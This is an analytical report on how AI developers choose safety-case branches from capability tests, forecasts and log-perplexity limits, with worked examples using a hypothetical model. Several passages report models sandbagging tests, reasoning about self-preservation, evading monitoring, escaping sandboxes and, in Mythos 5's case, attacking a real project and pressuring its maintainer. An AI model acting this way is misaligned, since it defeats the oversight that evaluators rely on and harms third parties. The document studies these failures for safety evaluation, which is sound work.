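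METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This judgement is reasonable, but it is based mostly on evidence from outside the test. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A template should specify in advance which evidence will count if the main test doesn't produce a reliable result.

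### Weak elicitation and awareness of tests

Poor elicitation biases the choice towards the low branch. If weak prompts or tools mean that Heron's test detects only 60 per cent of capable models, a negative result leaves a 17 per cent chance that Heron is above the threshold. A developer that still assumes a 90 per cent detection rate will estimate the chance at 4.8 per cent.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an uncertain result from tests of ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing it, the product apparently changed and began to answer after one short period of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds, instead of a long series of searches and calculations. Its scores on some questions about pathogens and molecular biology fell below those of o3, an older model. A tester who saw only the scores could have concluded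 that the agent lacked the ability to answer those questions.

Refusals can also hide what a model knows. OpenAI therefore tested a version of ChatGPT agent trained to help even with dangerous requests. In GPT-5.3-Codex's biology tests, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold. Doing so reduces the risk of wrongly clearing a model but can cause false alarms, since a model may refuse a question it couldn't have answered.

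More tests help if their errors are independent. A second clear result from an independent test with the same error rates would reduce the chance that Heron is above the threshold from 4.8 to 0.6 per cent. But if both tests use the same poor scaffold, the second adds very little information.

A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes did so on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score from an equally capable model harder to trust, although it doesn't show that Astra underperforms on purpose unprompted. Running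 more tests won't solve the problem if the model recognises those too.

A model that recognises a test can appear better behaved as well as less capable. METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment, so a short round of tests before release isn't enough.

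### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have both handled uncertain results by assuming the more dangerous possibility. If they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they apply the safeguards for models that have. The developer must therefore justify using the low branch, but can apply the stronger safeguards without first proving that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. But the model clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside red-teamers said it behaved differently from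 any model they had tested. Anthropic had started preparing the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, which made it easier to be cautious when the results were unclear. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

The rule didn't cover every new model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4 protections.

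OpenAI's case for caution with ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, relied more on a trend. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Experts who tried it found that it still made mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* describes the product's performance as similar to that of past models such as o3. But OpenAI considered its earlier models "on the cusp" of the High level, and thought that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. Its caution was sensible, because a developer that compares each model only with the last might never notice that one has reached the High level. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed that, despite the uncertainty, releasing the product without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

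Such a precaution can last a long time without anyone settling the original question. OpenAI also classified a version of GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence, and was still applying the same safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company's approach here was much closer to a selection rule. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out whole attacks on simulated networks. On the last test, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered these passes necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target. The security company Irregular also found that the model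 solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule out the capability.

A rule that requires a model to pass several tests before safeguards are triggered can miss capable models. If each of three independent tests catches 90 per cent of capable models, only 73 per cent will pass all three. OpenAI also considers other evidence and could make each test easy to pass. But a developer that adopts such a rule needs a wider margin on each test than it would with a single test.

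Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Altman's description blurred the difference between a finding and a precaution. A template should record which of the two applies, because a finding shows that the inability argument is false, while a precaution means only that the developer can't support it.

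OpenAI's precaution with GPT-6 Astra became a finding in less than a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The assessment was still preliminary, but OpenAI immediately paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A significant number of these jobs were still paused on 18 August.

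On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, which would make a false alarm more likely. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Agreement between several kinds of test is much stronger evidence than the perfect score alone.

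If OpenAI had waited for this finding, it would have worked on a Critical model for another 25 days under weaker controls. That is a good reason to act on uncertain results, though one case can't show how often such precautions are necessary. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might mistakenly stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity after release.

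The rule's main weakness is that neither company gives a probability at which it considers a capability ruled out. Taken literally, the rule would send every model to the strictest branch, because no test can rule out a dangerous capability with certainty. The companies evidently use a less demanding standard, since OpenAI ruled out High self-improvement ability for GPT-5.3-Codex. But without knowing that standard, a reviewer can't tell whether the company is applying it consistently. Heron's developer could state, for example, that the low branch requires less than a 2 per cent chance that the model is above the threshold. With a starting estimate of 30 per cent, the original test would then never be enough by itself to justify the low branch, but the stricter limit would be.

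### Testing with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test a model both with and without safeguards, whichever argument they use. This applies even when a developer already has enough evidence for one branch. If Heron can't help attackers, for example, its developer would still check whether it refuses their requests. The results support the current safety case and help the company plan for failures and for stronger models.

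They combine the two kinds of result into four situations:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, perhaps even as a download | May be safe now, but later models need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe through the developer's own interface, with strong security | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

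To illustrate this, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. They also rewrote some questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. If the capability limit were 60 per cent correct, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe to offer through an interface. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below this limit. If the limit were 80 per cent, all four models would count as lacking the dangerous capability, and GPT-4o's frequent compliance would matter mainly as a warning about its successors.

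The study is only a demonstration. The team had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions that the released models rarely refused. Knowing chemistry also falls far short of being able to make a weapon. But the study shows how much can depend on where someone sets a threshold, and why a developer should know how a model behaves on both sides of it.

For a template, the main benefit of having safeguards as well as a test is protection against choosing the wrong branch. Suppose the test clears Heron by mistake. If the developer has also built and tested the safeguards from the earlier example, the error adds $3 million a year to expected damage instead of $48 million. Testing the model without its safeguards is just as useful in the medium branch, because it shows how much harm a jailbreak or a stolen copy could cause.

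Bowen and colleagues recognise that a version trained to comply with every request is itself a security risk, so the developer has to restrict access to it. They also acknowledge that their proposal mainly addresses misuse. If a model deliberately hides its abilities, it could look weak without safeguards and well behaved with them, and the developer would then put it in the safest of the four categories.

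## Forecasting capabilities before training to choose a branch

A developer that starts preparing only after it has test results will usually be late. Outside reviewers spent three months on Google DeepMind's scheming argument, and Apollo Research plans to spend four inside OpenAI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear from week to week. The developer also has to hire security staff and build classifiers. If Heron will take six months to train, its developer has to decide at the start which branches to prepare for, so it needs an estimate of how capable Heron will be.

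It could try to forecast any of these:

- loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text
- benchmark scores, the model's results on a fixed set of test questions
- dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice break into a power company

Researchers can predict loss fairly well and benchmark scores much less well. The choice of branch depends on dangerous abilities, which are the hardest to predict.

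### From computing power to loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then extend to a large one. The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and the data became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

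*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), so its second and third terms come to about 0.083 and 0.163. Training takes roughly 6ND of compute, so with ten times as much, a developer could make both N and D about 3.2 times larger. The two terms would then fall to 0.056 and 0.118, lowering the predicted loss by about 0.07.

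OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous success of this method. OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, where L is loss and C is computing power, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss very accurately, without looking at any partial results.

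Some loss forecasts are less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on models larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions were not very accurate and got worse as the gap in computing power grew. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methods as GPT-4, but a team that changes its data or network design between the small runs and the large one can't assume that the old curve still applies.

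### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most one thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

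OpenAI set aside very hard problems, which small models solve too rarely to give a reliable success rate to extrapolate. These problems matter for a safety argument because they are the most likely to resemble a serious attack. GPT-4 did well on the Hindsight Neglect task, on which earlier models had got worse as they grew. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities were still hard to predict. It planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs and hoped others would do the same.

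*Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* reports a forecast by an outsider, who had less information and guessed at GPT-4's loss. The forecast was that GPT-4 would score 79.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the model scored 86.4 per cent.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) helps explain misses like this. It examined how a model's raw predictions are turned into a multiple-choice score, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90 per cent of questions. The next step in scoring, rescaling the probabilities so that the answers on offer add up to 100 per cent, reduced that share to 40 per cent. Marking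 each answer right or wrong weakened the link further.

Wrong answers make the score hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 1 per cent. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 per cent. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, as the scaling law predicted, but it now picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to forecast how the probability of each wrong answer changes.

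*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reported predicting the average error on 17 tasks for models trained with over 20 times the computing power of those used to make the prediction. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined that project's data on 46 individual tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

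The two results are compatible, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average. But an accurate average is little help to a developer choosing a safety argument, because that choice depends on a few particular tasks. If Heron turns out much better than expected at finding software flaws and much worse at writing poetry, its safety argument will be wrong even though the forecast of its average score can still be accurate.

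Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless choices can change the forecast. In one comparison, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether researchers measured loss on web text or code. They then compared two research projects' results on ten shared tasks. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean trend in the other. The models were small (at most a billion parameters in one of the projects), and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may fix some of the problems. For now, a developer would need to show that a forecast works for its own models and tests.

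*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, network design and how text is split into tokens, provided the pretraining data stayed fixed. The link is looser when the data varies. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on tasks. Post-training also weakens the link, because it can change a model's performance substantially with no extra pretraining, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

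### Forecasting from a score of zero

Suppose three small versions of Heron each fail all 20 simulated break-ins. Nobody can tell from three zeros whether the full model will complete 1 break-in or 15. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting around this by giving the models part of the answer. Testers can show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out. They can also let a stronger model influence each word the weaker one writes. Most models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help.

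Leaving out an adjustable floor and ceiling, the formula is

accuracy = σ(β<sub>1</sub>C + β<sub>2</sub>H + β<sub>3</sub>), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of computing power and H is the amount of help. Researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then put in the large model's computing power and set H to zero. If β<sub>2</sub> were four times β<sub>1</sub>, for example, showing another quarter of the solution would have the same effect as multiplying the computing power by ten.

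On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times more. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, using hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

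This might be the most useful of the new techniques for a template, because developers tend to be least sure about abilities that their current models lack. But all three benchmarks consist of mathematics or exam questions with worked solutions. A break-in can succeed in many ways, so it is less clear what a partial hint should contain. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero without help, because van Adrichem and colleagues consider those forecasts trivial. They matter for a safety argument, because if the method often predicted skills that never appeared, a developer would build safeguards it didn't need.

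An error of 4.3 points can also change which branch applies. Heron's low branch allows up to 8 solved tasks out of 40, or 20 per cent. A forecast of 17 per cent would leave its developer unsure whether Heron would exceed that limit.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. The method needs scores from a run already under way, so it comes too late for decisions about training data. It could still give a developer several weeks' warning that Heron is likely to need a stricter branch.

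### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Scaling laws need details that companies rarely publish. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that use public information, fitting each to the older of 38 existing models and checking it on the newer ones. Predicting benchmark scores from a model's release date alone gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they used the date to predict the model's Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and then used that rating to predict the score. Replacing the Elo rating with a summary of the model's scores on other benchmarks lowered the error to 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were easier to get for the leading models.

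They then forecast how AI agents would score in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills. They expected agents with a simple scaffold to score 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 55 per cent on Cybench. With the best publicly known scaffolds, they expected 87 and 66 per cent.

People were making similar forecasts by judgement at about the same time. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with what happened:

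| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking skills | 62% | 82% |

This is a decent record, especially for mathematics, but the largest error was on the benchmark most relevant to a dangerous ability. Pimpale and colleagues did little better on that benchmark, where even their forecast for the best scaffolds was 16 points too low. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for models that use more computing power to reason before they answer.

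Forecasters made the opposite mistake on software repair. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 per cent, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found progress on it surprisingly slow. The project's own scenario had predicted 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5. Ajeya Cotra, who also took the survey, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Forecasts can miss in either direction, so a developer can't correct them just by adding ten points to each.

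Pimpale and colleagues also show how much a forecast depends on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold, but the best public scaffold reached 62.2 per cent with the same model. Heron's developer should forecast the score it expects after the amount of fine-tuning and scaffolding work that the selection rule requires, so that the forecast can be compared with the test result.

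### From scores to dangerous abilities

Even a perfect forecast of Heron's Cybench score wouldn't tell its developer how many more attacks on hospitals would succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to connect the two. Researchers would take the harmful uplift they had measured in experiments on older models and fit a formula of the form

U ~ β<sub>1</sub>BM<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>BM<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>BM<sub>n</sub>

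U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is an estimate of how much uplift changes with that score. The benchmarks might include graduate-level exams for biology, and programming and exploit-writing tests for cybersecurity. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift by putting its actual or forecast scores into the formula, without repeating the experiment.

The idea is sensible, but little of the data it needs exists. Each experiment with human volunteers provides one value of U, and a formula with four benchmarks needs well over four values before it can be trusted at all. The formula also assumes that each extra point on a benchmark adds the same uplift, which seems unlikely near a threshold, where the last missing skill may matter more than all the earlier ones.

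Forecasters could instead predict when a company will say that its model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The survey for 2025 included four questions about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such questions are easy to score because they have clear answers. But OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent was a precaution, so a correct forecast of that rating might only have predicted the company's caution, not the model's capabilities.

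### One threshold on three trends

When nothing better is available, a developer can extend a trend in leading models' abilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, the measure METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, every 131 days for models since 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

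Suppose Heron will be ready in 180 days, and its developer and reviewer have agreed that a stricter branch applies if its time horizon reaches three times that of today's best model. If the time horizon doubles every d days, it will grow by a factor of 2<sup>180/d</sup> by then.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 180 days | Days until the horizon triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times | 141 |
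| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 208 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times | 311 |

Heron crosses the threshold only on the fastest trend. If the stricter branch's safeguards take 120 days to build, the developer has to start by day 60 to have them ready for release. On day 60, it will still have little direct evidence about Heron.

The recent trend probably deserves the most weight because it reflects current training methods, although it includes fewer models. But the developer might improve its forecast more by measuring today's models better than by choosing the right trend. The fastest and slowest trends differ by only about a factor of two after 180 days, while the confidence interval for Sol's time horizon covered an eightfold range even under METR's usual method. The developer would also have to explain why a time horizon based mostly on programming tasks is a good guide to the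 harm it is worried about.

### Pachocki's case for log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss itself to decide when developers should stop. The essay uses the term log-perplexity for a model's average loss per token on text it did not see in training. A lower value is better. If the logarithms are natural, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e<sup>−0.99</sup>, or about 37 per cent.

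| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki also says that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity appeared once losses fell below 0.8. He admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, went further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where.

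This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a branch by forecast, because a developer could have correctly predicted a loss of 0.76 and still not have known that it needed an argument about cyberattacks.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits before they know what models beyond those limits can do. They would set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models beyond the limit, and to have red teams attack the safety cases by the time anyone first uses those models. According to PYMNTS, he gave no number or date for the first limit.

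OpenAI proposed the idea as company policy eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Anews says Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote. It sets out two principles. The first is that AI should surpass people only within limits, which can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

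The second principle is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Log-perplexity has advantages as its trigger because a developer can estimate it before training with a scaling law and check it throughout the run. Suppose the limit is 0.70, and the developer of Heron estimates from small runs that the model will finish at 0.71, with a standard error of 0.02. Heron then has about a 31 per cent chance of finishing below the limit, and its developer could plan to stop early if it gets too close. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking for himself, also thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

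### What log-perplexity misses

The most serious objection is that log-perplexity only measures pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. From OpenAI's graph, thezvi concludes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in those years was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI started to classify products as High in biology during that period, a change that a limit based only on log-perplexity would have missed.

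Comparing companies is also difficult, because log-perplexity is an average per token and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their log-perplexities will be 0.8 and 1.0. Averaging over bytes, the basic units of stored text, would solve this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested doing this.

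Developers would still need to agree on the test data. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase. A model trained on more code may therefore score better than one trained on more biology papers, even if the second is more dangerous. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two results could be compared directly because both companies split text into tokens in the same way.

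The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a product of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and that it is unclear whether the graph corrects for the change. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify the figures and that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. An outside reviewer with access to the test data and the model could verify the figures. Enforcement is harder, since a company close to a limit would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

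Equal steps in log-perplexity also don't represent equal steps in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. So a safety margin of 0.02 that was generous at a loss of 0.9 could be far too small at 0.7.

These objections count against using log-perplexity to show that a model is safe, but much less against using it as a warning sign. A template could assign every model below an agreed log-perplexity to a stricter branch, and still require capability tests before any other model could use the low branch. Under that rule, GPT-5.2 would not have qualified for the low branch just because its pretraining resembled GPT-4's.

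### Deciding how much to prepare

A forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for planning. Suppose that building Heron's stricter safeguards early costs $3 million, which the developer wastes if Heron turns out not to need them. If Heron does need them and they aren't ready, the delay costs $30 million. Early preparation is worthwhile when the chance p that Heron will need them satisfies

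30p > 3(1 − p),

which means whenever p is above about 9 per cent. A developer that gives the fastest of METR's three trends even a one-in-five chance should therefore start building. It doesn't need to settle which trend is right.

The same approach works for other slow preparations, such as booking reviewers or finding volunteers for an uplift experiment. The developer can put most of its effort into the likely branches and do only the slowest parts of the others. Forecasts can also supply the starting estimate that the developer and reviewer need to interpret a clear test result.

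The developer should write its forecasts into the template before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding scores, because a forecast can help expose a bad test. Suppose small runs suggested Heron would solve about 30 of the 40 short tasks, its loss came out exactly as predicted, and it then solved only 6. The forecast might have been wrong, because performance on individual tasks scales irregularly. But weak elicitation or sandbagging would produce the same result, so the developer should investigate before using the low branch.

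A low forecast should never be enough to put a model in that branch. Forecasters underestimated hacking skills by about 20 points in one year, and no forecast covers an ability that nobody thought to test. Pachocki thinks progress may also become less regular. He can imagine AI systems producing many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. A developer that had planned around the trends of 2026 would then have much less time to prepare than it expected.

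## Whether prepared branches can cover surprising capability profiles

A developer can use forecasts to decide which branches to prepare first. But the second premise requires that one of the prepared branches fit whatever capability profile the finished model has. There is a quick argument that this is easy to guarantee.

### Why two branches seem to be enough

A model either has or lacks each capability that a template names. The developer uses an inability argument if the model lacks the capability and a safeguard argument if the model has it, so these two branches cover every possible model, however surprising.

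The logic is sound. It would also close the gap in Heron's template if the strictest branch were open to "any other result".

But the argument only works for capabilities that someone has named. A template that covers only cyberattacks would put a model with alarming biology skills in its low branch. The developer could try to fix this with a catch-all, such as "any ability to cause severe harm". Two branches would then cover every model. But no set of tests could show that a model lacks every harmful ability, so nobody could honestly use the low branch, and the high branch would need safeguards against harms that nobody had described. The difficulty is real, since Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear.

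The branches can also cover every possible model without providing a good safety argument for each one. For a model as capable as Astra, OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. The developer has to complete an argument about each route, and one or both arguments may be impossible to complete with the protections available.

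### 81 profiles and 12 arguments

The EU Code names four risk domains. If a template gives each domain three levels, a model can have any of 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 profiles. No developer is going to write 81 safety arguments before a training run, but if the domains don't affect one another, 12 sub-arguments are enough, one for each level in each domain. Once the results are in, the developer uses the four that match the model's levels. A fifth domain would triple the number of profiles to 243 but add only three sub-arguments.

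The developer would still have to show that the four risks are acceptable in total, but that is a fairly small addition.

The bigger problem is that cyber ability affects the other domains. Suppose Heron's developer wants to test how much Heron knows about pathogens, using a version trained to answer every question. The developer argues that this version is safe to run because it will stay in a sandbox with no internet access. That is a good argument if Heron is a mediocre hacker, but an excellent hacker might escape the sandbox, so the biology argument would fail even though Heron's biology score is the same.

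Strong cyber ability can also weaken inability arguments. These arguments rely on test scores, which a model can make meaningless if it can tamper with the scoring software.

If cyber ability affects every other argument, the developer needs a version of each of the nine remaining sub-arguments for each of the three cyber levels. That makes 27, plus 3 for cyber itself, or 30. If only the top cyber level threatens containment, two versions of each are enough and the total falls to 21. A large company could write that many, but it would first have to notice the interaction. Four domains at three levels give 54 pairs of levels from different domains to consider, and testing each domain separately gives no direct evidence about any of them.

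### Four kinds of surprise

A model can surprise its developer by having an ability that isn't on the list, being strong in one part of a domain and weak in another, combining abilities that testers measured separately, or behaving in a way that no capability test measures. Prepared branches cover some of these surprises much better than others.

Examples of unlisted abilities are hard to give, because anyone who describes one can also add it to the list. A test AISI reported in April 2026 suggests what one might look like. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. A list of harms such as cyberattacks and weapons could easily omit the ability to infer such details, but this ability might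 help a model distinguish a test from real use, which matters to every argument based on tests.

Uneven profiles are common even within one domain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on the company's tasks in attacking networks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent. On evading detection it scored only 52 per cent, about the same as Sol. A template with a single cyber level would hide this difference, even though an argument that relies on monitoring depends much more on evasion than on the other two skills. Splitting the domain wherever an argument depends on one part of it would fix this, adding sub-arguments but no new kind of reasoning.

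Combinations of capabilities are harder to anticipate. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models. Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* how Anthropic's model failed to get the protected information it was asked for and then submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model also invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attack failed. A hacking test might have measured the model's skill with code, and a persuasion experiment its skill at applying pressure, but neither would have shown what it could do with both.

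The same incident shows how behaviour can differ from capability. When Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent under similar conditions. Starting such an attack takes much less skill than completing one, so most of that gap probably reflects the models' tendencies rather than their capabilities. A selection rule based only on capabilities could assign all four models the same safety argument.

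### Which assumption failed at Hugging Face

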